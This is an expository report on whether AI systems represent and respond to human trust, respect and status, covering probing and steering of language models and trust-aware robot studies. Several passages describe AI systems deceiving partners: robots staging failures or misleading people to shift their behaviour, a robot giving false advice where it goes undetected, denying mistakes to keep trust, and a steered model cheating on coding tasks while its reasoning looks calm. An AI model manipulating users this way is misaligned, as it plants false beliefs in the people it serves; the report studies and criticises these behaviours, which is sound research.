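# Can AI systems represent and respond to respect, trust and admiration when they work with people?

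## What respect, trust, admiration and status are, and what it takes to represent them

People who work together keep track of whose figures need a second look, whose advice is worth asking for and who has the last word, and they act on what they know. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this ability in 1920 as social intelligence. *Human-Centered Artificial Social Intelligence (HC-ASI)* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to give machines some of this ability. Trust, respect, admiration and status are much of what people track. From here on, an AI system represents one of these if it has an internal state that varies with it, such as a state that varies with how far a person trusts the system, and uses that state in producing its behaviour.

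Suppose an engineer and an AI assistant are checking the load calculation for a steel beam. The assistant reports that the total is too low because the spreadsheet leaves out a partition wall that the drawings show standing on the beam. The engineer replies, "No, the figure stands." She may doubt the assistant because it mixed up two units the day before. She may have copied in two junior colleagues and not want a machine to correct her in front of them. Or she may know that the client dropped the wall last week and nobody has updated the drawings.

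If she doubts the assistant, it should show its working line by line, so that she can check the result without having to trust it. If she is defending her standing, the correction has to stay, because the beam is still carrying more than the sheet allows for. But the assistant could put it as a question or send it to her alone. If she knows better, it should ask what has changed and redo the sum. An assistant that mistakes wounded standing for superior knowledge will drop a correct warning about a beam, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it will keep tactfully pressing a wrong number. It can't tell which reading is right from her four words alone. Pan and colleagues note that identical social cues can mean entirely different things in different contexts, and here the evidence is in yesterday's error, the list of recipients and the client's decision. More than one reading may be true, since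 she can distrust the assistant and also be right about the wall.

### Telling the four apart

Trust is willingness to depend on someone who could let you down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* says that the person who trusts accepts some vulnerability and relies on the other to be both competent and willing. People usually trust each other to do particular things, in the form "A trusts B to do X". For example, the engineer may well trust the assistant to add up a column but not to read a drawing.

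Reliance is the observable act of depending on another, and it can occur without trust. People rely on alarm clocks, but when a clock fails they are disappointed, and it would be odd for them to feel betrayed. The philosopher Annette Baier separated reliance from trust in roughly this way. A confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill, and plans around it, without trusting the victim. An engineer whose firm requires her to run every sheet through the assistant relies on it whatever she thinks of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, past some point, the more someone monitors and constrains another person, the less they trust them. So a log of the engineer's daily use records reliance, but we can't infer much about her trust from it until we also know how much of the assistant's output she redoes by hand.

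Baier would probably say that a faulty assistant can only disappoint the engineer, so by her distinction the engineer never trusts it. Under the looser definition above, a machine can let someone down simply by getting a sum wrong when they were counting on it. This is the definition that experiments can use.

Respect can mean giving due weight to someone's standing as a person, whatever their merits, or thinking well of their character or skill. Admiration is approval of someone's excellence or praiseworthy actions, often with a wish to learn from them. Status is how highly others rank a person, and it governs who defers to whom.

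A person can easily have some of these without the others. The engineer has a colleague who checks every unit twice and has never had an interesting idea. She trusts his arithmetic completely but has no wish to be like him. She admires a designer whose bridges she has studied for years, but she wouldn't rely on him to send a drawing by Friday. The head of her department gets the last word in every meeting, though hardly anyone there thinks much of his judgement, so he has status without the second kind of respect. She treats a trainee with respect, listening to the trainee's points and answering them properly, but doesn't trust the trainee's numbers and redoes them herself.

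A speaker's rank also affects how a sentence is understood. "No, the figure stands" is an objection from an equal, but something closer to an instruction from a supervisor. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Earp and three co-authors, 2025) describes earlier work in which people judged refusing a reasonable order to be worse where they expected hierarchy, as between boss and employee, and neglecting someone's emotional needs to be worse between friends. It is not yet known whether people apply such expectations to machines, and the paper is largely a proposal for research to find out.

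### What a partner model can hold

In this report, a machine's partner model is whatever it stores or computes about the person it works with. The model may be a table with a row for each user or a pattern spread across a neural network. Either form can hold three kinds of content about trust or respect, which people often fail to distinguish when they talk about "modelling trust".

One is the machine's own assessment of the person, such as whether this engineer is competent with loads and reports site conditions accurately. *TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of content. It examines whether an assistant trusts its user, meaning that the assistant acts on a claim it cannot verify, even though the claim could be mistaken or deceptive and make its answer wrong. "The client dropped the wall" is such a claim. An assistant can distrust the engineer in this sense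 without refusing the request. It can still finish the check, for instance by giving the load with and without the wall. In each of the paper's 2,000 paired conversations, both the trusting and the distrusting reply complete the request.

Another is the assistant's estimate of the person's attitude to it, including how far she trusts it and for which tasks. The assistant may rate her highly even though she rates it poorly. This is quite likely after the mix-up over units, and the sensible response is for the assistant to show its working, whether or not her own figures are good.

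The third estimate is the machine's estimate of how the person thinks the machine regards them. Suppose the assistant rates her highly, but its whole message was "The load is wrong." She may conclude that it thinks she is careless. The other two estimates don't include this belief, which can be false. The second reading of her reply depends most on it, since people defend their standing when they think someone has questioned it. In that case, a long proof that the assistant's arithmetic is sound would address a doubt she does not have and might make things worse.

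Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a machine could judge well which of its users' claims to believe without representing what those users think of it.

### Four tests

Philosophers have worked on when an internal state of a language model counts as representing something. Language models, which underlie most current AI assistants, are programs that learn from large bodies of text to predict what comes next. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. These conditions can be turned into four practical tests for whether a system represents respect, trust,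 admiration or status.

1. An observer can read the notion off the system. Some internal state varies with how far the engineer trusts the assistant.
2. It holds in new situations, with other wording, other tasks and other people.
3. It changes behaviour, in ways that make sense given what the state stands for.
4. It tracks this partner, and does more than respond to the word "trust" or to talk about trust.

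Yetman defines carrying information precisely in terms of mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the average surprise in learning the value of X and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. If X is her trust and Y is the machine's state, the mutual information is above zero whenever the state removes any uncertainty about her trust. This is so easy to satisfy that the first test is not enough on its own. The fourth test, which goes beyond Yetman's conditions, is needed because trust and respect are relations between particular parties. A model trained on a million novels could have an excellent grasp of trust in general and still hold no information about this engineer.

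A very simple partner model with the rule "if the user says thanks, raise trust by one" passes the first test. Anyone can print the trust number, and it probably carries a little information, since people who accept a correction tend to say thanks more often than people who reject it.

The rule soon fails in new situations. "Good catch, I've changed it" adds nothing to the count, while "Thanks, but no" adds one, and so does a pasted email that ends "Thanks, Mark". The rule also doesn't change the assistant's behaviour, because nothing uses the count. Its designer could have the assistant stop showing its working once the count passes ten, but that would make matters worse. A courteous engineer who doubts every figure would soon get bare answers, while a curt one who accepts everything would get pages of working, because the count ranks their trust the wrong way round. A thermostat can work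 with a design this crude because little besides the warmth of the room bends its metal strip, whereas people say thanks for many reasons besides trust.

Yetman discusses earlier criteria by the philosopher Harding, who required that a representation be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent. The number in the rule is always correct as a count of thanks, and becomes wrong only when somebody labels it "trust". Yetman does not adopt Harding's requirement, arguing that an inaccurate map can still serve a driver who keeps to the roads it shows correctly, and that representations explain robust behaviour, whether or not it succeeds. It still seems useful to ask whether a partner model could be wrong, because the engineer's conduct should be able to contradict an estimate of her trust. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets stricter criteria for beliefs (accuracy, coherence,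 uniformity and use), but a rough estimate of a colleague's attitude need not meet all of them.

Failure on the second test is a matter of degree. Yetman points out that robustness depends on the task and the environment. The rule would work well enough at a help desk where customers say thanks exactly when they accept the advice, but it fails for the engineer.

### Probes and steering

Yetman disputes some critics' claim that language models are look-up tables, which match inputs to stored outputs much as a large set of rules like this one would. The main counterexample is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on move lists from the board game Othello. When they withheld a quarter of the possible games from training, the model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on the full range of games. A plain look-up table would have had no entries for the withheld games.

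Yet good behaviour does not prove that a system is using a representation. Yetman gives the example of a driver who reaches a school from a new starting point. She may be using a map, or she may be turning right at every corner in a town where that happens to work. An assistant that answers the engineer well might likewise be following a habit that suits most engineers. Finding out requires looking inside the system, and there are two main ways to do that.

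A probe tests whether a concept can be read from a model's internal activity. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers that change them. To build a probe for trust, a researcher would collect conversations with a known level of trust, run them through the model, record the activations at one layer, and train a small classifier to predict the level from those numbers alone. If it predicts well on conversations it has not seen, the activations contained information about trust. The classifier has to be small because a large one might compute the level of trust itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, since another probe might find information that the first one missed.

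A probe can also detect something that only correlates with its target in the training examples. Yetman recounts an experiment in which probes separated true statements from false ones with accuracies between 72% and 97% but did far worse on negated versions of the same statements, with some falling below chance. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a study of whether models represent what a speaker intends, guards against this by matching the surface wording of its examples, testing on phrasings that were not in the probe's training data, and comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only which words occur. These checks address the second test and partly the fourth.

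Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the comparison with wording into a general method. Every probe score should stand between a floor, which is how well simple features of the text already predict the answer, and a ceiling, which is the best that anything could do with the full input. What matters is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Researchers trained probes of truth on statements about numbers and tested them on translations. The probes scored 0.97, while the text alone scored 0.49, no better than chance. With a ceiling of 1, the probes achieved 0.94 of the possible improvement over the text alone, so the wording accounts for very little of the result. Well-known probes that read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from inside a chat model scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but a classifier that saw only short runs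 of text from the conversations scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attribute, and Garg concludes that such scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. A probe for the engineer's trust would have the same problem if people in its training conversations announced how much they trusted the assistant.

Steering changes a model's activations to test whether its output changes. While the model runs, the researcher adds or subtracts some of the direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept. In symbols, h becomes h + αv, where h is the list of activations at a layer, v is the direction, and α sets how much of it to add or subtract. In Othello-GPT, researchers used this method to change one disc from "yours" to "mine" in the model's internal representation of the board, and the model's predicted moves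 changed to fit the altered board.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used both methods on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the activations over those stories and subtracted the average across all emotions to get that emotion's direction. To check that the directions followed meaning, they varied only the number in a sentence about taking a painkiller. According to the developer's summary of the study, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, the reading for "afraid" rose as the dose became life-threatening, while the reading for "calm" fell. To test steering, they had the model choose between pairs of activities and used the choices to give each activity a rating,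 like a chess rating. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

A result like this bears directly on the third test, but steering results can be hard to interpret. If steering changes nothing, the state may still have mattered, because a second mechanism can produce the same output. If steering does have an effect, it may have changed something slightly different from what the researcher intended. Lasnier and colleagues made six models more or less trusting of the user by steering either on the user's last message or on the reply as the model produced it. The effects were similar, but the directions learned for the two places had little in common. They accept that a steering effect alone would not show that trust has a single direction of its own, separate from related concepts.

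The first and third tests can also give different results for the same state. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) tested whether a model encodes its conversation partner's expertise when the partner never states it. They generated 28 dialogues about planning research, between characters ranging from a high-school student to a professor, and probed an 80-layer model just before it produced each turn. Expertise was easiest to read at layer 8, where the probe's accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.25 for guessing and 0.32 for a classifier using surface features. They then took the difference between the model's activations with an expert partner and with a less expert one, inserted it at various depths, and measured how much of it reached the last layer. About 1% did when it was inserted at layer 8, compared with 86% at layer 36.

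Some rise with depth is expected, because a change made in a later layer has to persist through fewer layers. But random changes of the same size produced no comparable pattern, and the transition appeared in the same region under a second measure that used no probe. In the authors' words, "decodability does not establish function". The study used one model and a small set of artificial dialogues written by the same model family, so the layer numbers should not be applied to other systems without checking. Relatedly, *They Infer What You Meant* reports that models represent what a speaker intends more reliably than they act on it. An assistant might therefore hold a decodable estimate that the engineer is defending her standing and still answer as though she had made a point about arithmetic.

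The fourth test is probably the hardest to meet with the evidence that these methods usually supply. *Do You Trust Me?* (2026) trains classifiers on the activations of language models as they process narratives of high and low trust. A positive result would concern trustworthiness as a quality of a story, and would leave open whether the model also represents the trustworthiness of the person typing. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text rather than the emotions of any one character, although the model can recover who felt what by looking back at earlier points. A high reading for anger while the assistant drafts its answer to the engineer could therefore reflect her anger, the anger of a client in an email she pasted, or the tone of the reply. To tie the reading to her, an experimenter would have to keep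 the words the same and change the partner. For example, two engineers could each say "No, the figure stands", one having accepted every earlier correction and the other none, and the experimenter could check whether the model's state and its reply both change.

A system could pass all four tests without feeling anything. Yetman's standard examples of representation, such as the cognitive map, guide behaviour without being conscious, and Sofroniew and colleagues say their findings do not imply that the model has any subjective experience of emotion. The assistant's own words are weak evidence even of how it functions. Anthropic reports that steering a model towards desperation made it cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, in some cases while its written reasoning still read as calm and methodical. An internal state can therefore affect behaviour without showing in the text, so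 an assistant that writes "I respect your judgement" to the engineer has not yet shown that it holds any estimate of her judgement.

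## Estimating how far a partner trusts the machine

It is hard to tell whether a language-model assistant holds any estimate of how far the engineer trusts it. A designer can avoid this difficulty by building in the estimate as a number that the machine updates and uses to plan. A lot of later work builds on the robot that Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) describe in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*.

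The robot is an arm that clears a table together with a person. The table holds three sealed plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. When the robot reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or moves the object instead. The team scores 1 point when the robot clears a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team loses nothing if the robot drops a bottle, because the person can pick it up, but it loses 4 points for a dropped can and 9 for a broken glass. The team scores nothing for an object the person moves. In one study the robot could handle everything on the table, yet inexperienced participants stopped it on its way to the glass because they feared the glass would break. They trusted the robot less than its ability warranted, so the team missed points it could have scored.

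### A hidden number

A person's next action may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the number of possible histories soon becomes too large to plan with. Chen and colleagues compress the history into one number, θ, the person's current trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A Markov decision process lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads from one situation to another, and the rewards. This one is partially observable because the robot can see which objects are still on the table but not how much the person trusts it.

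The robot can't observe the person's trust directly, so it keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each of the seven possible trust levels. It might start by giving 10% to level 2, 30% to level 3 and so on. The robot's policy specifies an action for every combination of remaining objects and belief state. Chen and colleagues call the whole model a trust-POMDP. When choosing an action, the robot considers the points the action earns now and how it will affect the person's trust or the robot's estimate of that trust.

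Two rules connect trust to events, and Chen and colleagues learned both from data. One describes how trust changes after each attempt:

next trust ~ N(αθ + β, σ)

The next level of trust comes from a normal distribution, a bell curve centred at αθ + β with a spread of σ. Each kind of outcome has its own α, β and σ, so a successful bottle moves trust differently from a broken glass. For example, with invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 1.4 for a success, trust of 3 rises to 3.8 on average, while trust of 6 rises only to 6.2. With invented values of α = 0.7 and β = 0.3 for a failure, trust of 6 drops to 4.5 on average and trust of 3 drops to 2.4. The real curves had roughly this shape. People who trusted the robot more lost more trust after a failure and gained less after a success, and their trust stayed level or fell slightly when they stepped in themselves.

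The other rule describes what the person does. Trust sets the person's belief b that the robot will succeed with the object it is reaching for, through b = S(γθ + η). Here S is the sigmoid function, S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The values of γ and η differ between objects, so the same trust can go with confidence about bottles and doubt about the glass. The person then lets the robot proceed with probability

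S(b · r_success + (1 − b) · r_failure)

The sum in brackets is the average score the person expects from letting the robot carry on. Stepping in scores zero, so the person will probably let the robot carry on if the sum is positive and step in if it is negative. The formula allows for people who sometimes pick the worse option.

### What one choice reveals

The robot can also apply the second rule in reverse to infer a person's trust from their behaviour. Suppose, using invented values, that a person with high trust gives the robot a 95% chance of success with any object (b = 0.95), while a person with low trust gives it a 70% chance (b = 0.70). The robot considers only these two possibilities and starts by treating them as equally likely.

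The robot reaches for the glass. A person with high trust expects 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (−9) = 2.4 points from letting it carry on, and does so with probability S(2.4), or about 0.92. A person with low trust expects 0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × (−9) = −0.6 points and lets it carry on with probability 0.35. If the person does let the robot take the glass, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of high trust:

0.92 / (0.92 + 0.35) ≈ 0.72

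If the person intervenes, the calculation uses the chances of intervening, and the probability of high trust falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.65), or about 0.11. The same steps for all three objects give these results:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Chance of permission, high trust | Chance of permission, low trust | Probability of high trust after permission | Probability of high trust after intervention |
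|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | +1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 52% | 46% |
| Fish can | +2 | −4 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 61% | 26% |
| Wine glass | +3 | −9 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 72% | 11% |

Letting the robot take a bottle moves the estimate only from 50% to 52%, because dropping a bottle does no harm and so both kinds of person have good reason to allow it. If trust stayed constant, the person would have to let the robot take twelve or thirteen bottles in a row before it learned as much as it does from being allowed to take one glass. Intervening on the glass is the most informative act, because people who trust the robot rarely do it.

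The same holds outside robotics. An engineer who lets her AI assistant tidy the wording of a note shows only a little trust in it, because a mistake would probably do little harm. She shows much more trust if she puts its load figure into the drawings without redoing the calculation. A system that gave every accepted suggestion equal weight would base its estimate of her trust mostly on low-risk cases.

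Moving bottles can still raise trust, since people trust a robot more when they see it succeed. But the robot has to assume that this has happened. After three bottles, its estimate of the person's trust has risen mainly because the first rule is that people in general respond to success this way. The robot has learned very little about the person beside it.

### Bottles first, glass last

To fit the two rules, Chen and colleagues collected usable data from 222 people, who did the task online with videos of the robot and reported their trust at the start and after each object. They also fitted a rival model in which people's opinions about each object never change. The trust model fitted better. Its log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the observed data, was −153.37, against −156.40 for the rival, so the data are about twenty times as probable under the trust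 model.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the trust model has four more adjustable numbers than the other model. It has two instead of one for each of the three kinds of object, and another for the noise in people's trust ratings. A model with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better whether or not it is right. A common correction, Akaike's information criterion, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each extra number. Here it would subtract 4 units, which is more than the whole gap between the models. The correction is only a rough guide in this case, because Chen and colleagues averaged over many possible parameter values instead of looking for a single best set. They describe the fit of both models as fairly low and attribute this to large differences between people. On these data alone, it would be reasonable to doubt that the hidden number is needed.

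The experiments with the finished robot gave clearer results. Chen and colleagues compared their trust-aware robot with a short-sighted one that ignored trust and picked up the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Neither robot dropped anything, and the trust-aware one had no access to people's questionnaire answers. In the online experiment, the 101 people who worked with the trust-aware robot intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass than the other 100 people, and their teams scored significantly more (F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006). Another 20 people worked with a real arm, ten with each version. Nobody stopped the trust-aware arm from taking the can, people intervened 71% less often on the glass, and scores were again higher (F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004).

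So the order of the objects matters a good deal. It is less clear that the robot's estimate of its partner matters, because no group worked with a robot that had no partner model and just followed the rule "easy things first". Such a robot might have done just as well. People's average trust over the task also did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues explain this partly by saying that early events affect trust more. The few people who let the short-sighted robot take the glass at the start saw it succeed at the hardest job straight away, and their trust rose steeply.

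By design, this robot meets two of the four tests for representing trust, because anyone can read its estimate of trust and its actions depend on that estimate. The fourth test, whether it tracks the particular partner, requires a case in which the robot treats two people differently because they behaved differently. Chen and colleagues describe such a case, but only in simulation.

### Failing on purpose

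People can also trust a machine too much. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is at the task. People turn down useful help when their trust is too low and let failures through when it is too high. To study excessive trust, Chen and colleagues changed the simulated robot to break the glass nine times out of ten. Letting it take the glass then loses the team 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9), so the person should step in. They also allowed the robot to fail deliberately with any object, cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3, and computed the best policy.

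The robot reaches for the can first to measure trust. If the person lets it carry on, the robot infers that trust is high. It then drops the bottles on purpose, so that the person is likely to intervene by the time it reaches for the glass. If the person takes the can, the robot infers that trust is already low, skips the deliberate failures and soon goes for the glass. The can is a sensible first choice because, as the table shows, reaching for the glass would reveal more but risk losing 7.8 points, and reaching for a bottle would reveal almost nothing.

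The robot's deception follows from the scores; nobody programmed it. Dropping three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, so it raises the robot's expected score if it cuts the chance that the person lets the robot move the glass by more than about 12 percentage points (0.9 / 7.8). With the bottles' original point values, the robot would give up as much as 3 points, and the cut would have to be about 38 percentage points. This is probably why Chen and colleagues had to lower the bottles' point values.

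The robot that fails on purpose was tested only in simulation, not with participants. Over 10,000 simulated runs, its policy scored −1.36 on average, against −1.65 for a policy that maximised the person's trust. The difference is statistically significant, but with that many runs even a very small difference would be. The result still supports the modest conclusion that a robot with known weaknesses should not try to maximise trust.

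Real people may not respond to staged failures the way simulated people do. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and had them bet money after each video on the robot or a coin toss. After a failure, later successes restored the robot's perceived reliability. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), a robot made intentional errors while it washed younger adults. Their trust fell when the errors began, then returned to its starting level even though the errors continued. The warning from a dropped bottle may therefore wear off, at least if some time passes before the robot reaches for the glass.

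There is a fairly simple case for calling this manipulation. The robot can lift the bottles but pretends that it can't, to change what the person does next. The person forms a false belief about the bottles from evidence that the robot made up. The trick also depends on the person's good faith, since the model assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. In *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, Carli and Najjar (2021) raise a related objection to robots that try to increase trust. They argue that trust is a state of mind, so a design aimed mainly at raising it interferes with how people perceive things and form their will. They would prefer designers to ask how much trust suits a given purpose and to make the machine more trustworthy. Their argument seems to apply to lowering trust as well.

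The robot's behaviour is defensible because it shares its partner's goal and the partner is about to make a serious mistake. Chen and colleagues describe the behaviour as calibration, and point out that people can tell each other their limits, whereas this arm cannot speak. If it can signal only through movement, dropping a plastic bottle is a warning that does little harm.

The problem with this defence is that people trust others to do particular things. The staged failures bring the person closer to the truth about the glass, but make them wrong about the bottles, which they had judged correctly before. The model can't represent this new error because it has a single θ for the whole robot, which Chen and colleagues list among its limitations. By the definition of calibrated trust, the robot has replaced one error with another. This is worthwhile here because a glass costs so much more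 than a bottle, but the person may keep carrying bottles that the robot could have carried.

Suppose the robot could say, "I drop most glasses, so please take this one." The message would correct only the belief that is wrong, and the robot could give it without dropping any bottles or estimating trust. By the formula for the person's choice, someone who accepts that the robot succeeds one time in ten lets it take the glass about 4 times in 10,000. The person with low trust in the worked example, who still gives it a 70% chance of success, lets it take the glass 35% of the time. In theory, then, telling people has a large advantage, provided that they believe the message and act on it. It also doesn't require the robot to hide its purpose, as the staged failure does, because a robot that explained it was dropping a bottle to make the person watch it with the glass would no longer need to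 drop the bottle.

### Taking advantage of a trusting partner

The robot at the table scores points only when its partner does. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, study what happens when a robot and its partner have different interests. They also define trust differently, as a person's assumption that the robot's actions are its best way of reaching its goal and were not chosen to influence whoever is watching. This is trust in the robot's sincerity, whereas Chen and colleagues' θ measures trust in its ability.

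In the main example, a person and a robot set a table over two rounds. Each plate on the table earns both of them one point, but each would prefer the other to do the carrying. Only one of them can carry in each round, up to two plates. The robot loses 0.2u² points for carrying u plates in a round, and the person loses 0.25u². If the person knows how many points the robot loses for carrying, the robot carries two plates in each round. It ends with 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4 points, and the person, who carries none, ends with 4.

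Now suppose the person doesn't know how hard carrying is for the robot. The robot brings one plate in the first round and stops. A trusting person concludes that carrying must be hard for it, estimating the difficulty at 0.43 when it is really 0.2, and brings two plates in the second round. The robot ends with 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 points and the person with 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. The table has one plate fewer, and the person has lost half of the 4 points by believing that carrying was hard for the robot. A person who considers that the robot might be misleading them keeps all 4 points, but only if they already know something about how hard carrying is for it. With hardly any idea of that at the start, even a suspicious person ends up with 2.

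Misleading a person can also help them. In another simulation, a robot and a person push a table towards a target. The robot starts by pulling the table the wrong way, which convinces the person that it will be little help, so the person takes over. Both did better than when the robot pushed straight for the target, though this advantage can disappear if the person does not learn from the robot's actions in the way the robot assumes.

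Losey and Sadigh also tried the idea on ten volunteers, who balanced a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. One version always helped. The other began by unbalancing the pendulum so that people would do more of the work, and they did, although the pendulum spent less time upright. Both versions had the goal of keeping the pendulum upright, but when the volunteers rated on a seven-point scale whether this was the robot's goal, they gave the helpful version 5.60 and the other 3.45. They felt they understood the two about equally well (5.45 and 5.05, with no significant difference), so they had misread the second robot without noticing. Losey and Sadigh suggest that such a robot could be useful in rehabilitation, where patients often get too much assistance. A patient might well agree to this in advance, but the volunteers were not given that choice.

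An accurate estimate of trust is as useful to a machine for exploiting a partner as for helping one, and which it does depends on its reward. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot advising a person who does the opposite of its advice when trust is low. The robot learned to lower the person's trust so that it could steer them by giving bad advice. Rewarding the robot for building trust corrected this without much loss in team performance.

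Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, made the reward depend on the robot's estimate of its partner's trust. The title refers to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. The researchers used a version of the card game Cheat, again with simulated people. An opponent lays cards face down and says what they are, and the robot's partner decides whether to accuse the opponent of cheating. The robot secretly has the answer and advises the partner. When the researchers rewarded it only for the team's results, it often gave wrong advice to partners who trusted it little, because it predicted they would do the opposite.

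If the opponent has cheated, the partner's call turns the cards over and can expose the false advice. In those cases the new reward cut successful reverse psychology from 3,484 uses to 192. If the opponent has not cheated, the trick works by stopping the partner from calling, so the cards stay face down and nobody finds out. In those cases its use rose from 454 to 1,468. Yu and colleagues consider this a good balance between trust and performance. It could equally be a warning, because the reward punished the loss of trust and the robot learned to deceive where it would not lose any. When trust was low, the team got the right result 42% of the time under the new reward, compared with 73% under the original reward and 53% with random advice. It is also unclear how the reward works, because the formula applies the trust bonus when trust is low, but in one passage the bonus applies when trust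 is high.

Designers can also set requirements for trust directly. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested this with 21 people in a driving simulator. A designer can require a self-driving car to visit three junctions in order, keep the driver's trust from falling below 2 out of 7 on the way, and arrive with at least a 50% probability that trust is 6 or more. This makes the designer's aim visible, which is better than leaving it to a reward. But a car can meet the requirement without deserving the driver's trust. For example, a car that handles oncoming trucks badly could meet it by choosing roads without trucks.

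### Trust-aware assistants since 2025

Most of the machines described so far influence trust through what they do. An assistant that gives advice can also explain itself, and recent systems are designed to do so at the right moment. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave people 30 problems each. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses. They answered each problem alone, saw the assistant's answer with a confidence figure, and then made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

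Trust at the start of a problem strongly predicted whether people would switch to the assistant's answer when they disagreed with it, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95. Both high and low trust led to mistakes. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The doctors' assistant gave accurate confidence figures, so answers it marked as 60% certain were right about 60% of the time. Telling people how reliable an answer is therefore does not always stop them from trusting it too much.

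Explanations given at the right time helped more. The assistant added an explanation supporting its answer when trust was 4 or lower, and a reason the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. The supporting explanations reduced wrongful rejection by 13–31% at low trust, and the counter-explanations reduced wrongful acceptance by 10–23% at high trust. Groups that saw the explanations on every problem, regardless of trust, generally benefited less, and doctors who always saw supporting explanations made worse decisions overall. These comparisons with a fixed rule, which the table-clearing experiments lacked, suggest that knowing the person's trust does help.

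Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the test on the science questions with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group. At moments of very low or very high trust, people made the right final choice 67.8% of the time when the assistant adapted to their trust and 58.4% when it did not. Wrongful rejection at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and wrongful acceptance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. The model is small by current standards, but a stronger one could use the same method, which needs only an answer and some reasons for and against it.

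This resembles the staged failure in some ways, because the assistant shows different things to different people to change how they react. The main difference is that the assistant uses reasons people can examine for themselves. One of the other methods was less honest, because it showed people with low trust a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking when it was doing no extra reasoning. This did not help, but a ten-second pause for people with high trust did reduce over-reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust, which a designer could do here without spoiling the method.

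However, their thresholds are cruder than calibration. The assistant treats trust above 8 as a problem even when the assistant is far better at the task than the person, and Srinivasan and Thomason accept that high trust may not be a problem in that case.

A machine can also choose its words to protect trust that it has not earned. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, fitted a hidden-trust model to the choices of 16 people, who decided in each of 60 trials whether to send a robot with medicine or steer it themselves. Trust in this model is either high or low. After a failed delivery the robot gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The model estimates these probabilities:

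| Robot's message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

A robot that used this model to keep trust high would deny its mistakes. Judged by points alone, the trust that denial protects was misplaced, because steering by hand earned more on average than sending the robot. Steering by hand always earned 30 points, while a robot delivery earned 50 if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it earned 12.5 points on average. It would have needed a success rate of about 87% to match steering by hand. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault, and their sample of sixteen people is too small to settle which message works best.

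Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant had a great advantage because people told it how much they trusted it. When the researchers tried to infer trust from the record of past problems instead, the results were poor. They tried five methods, including the assistant's accuracy over the last five problems and a small trained model. The best correlation with people's own ratings on new data was 0.51. No method had an F1 score above 0.5 for picking out moments of high or low trust. F1 combines the share of flagged moments that were right with the share of true moments that were found, and a perfect score is 1.

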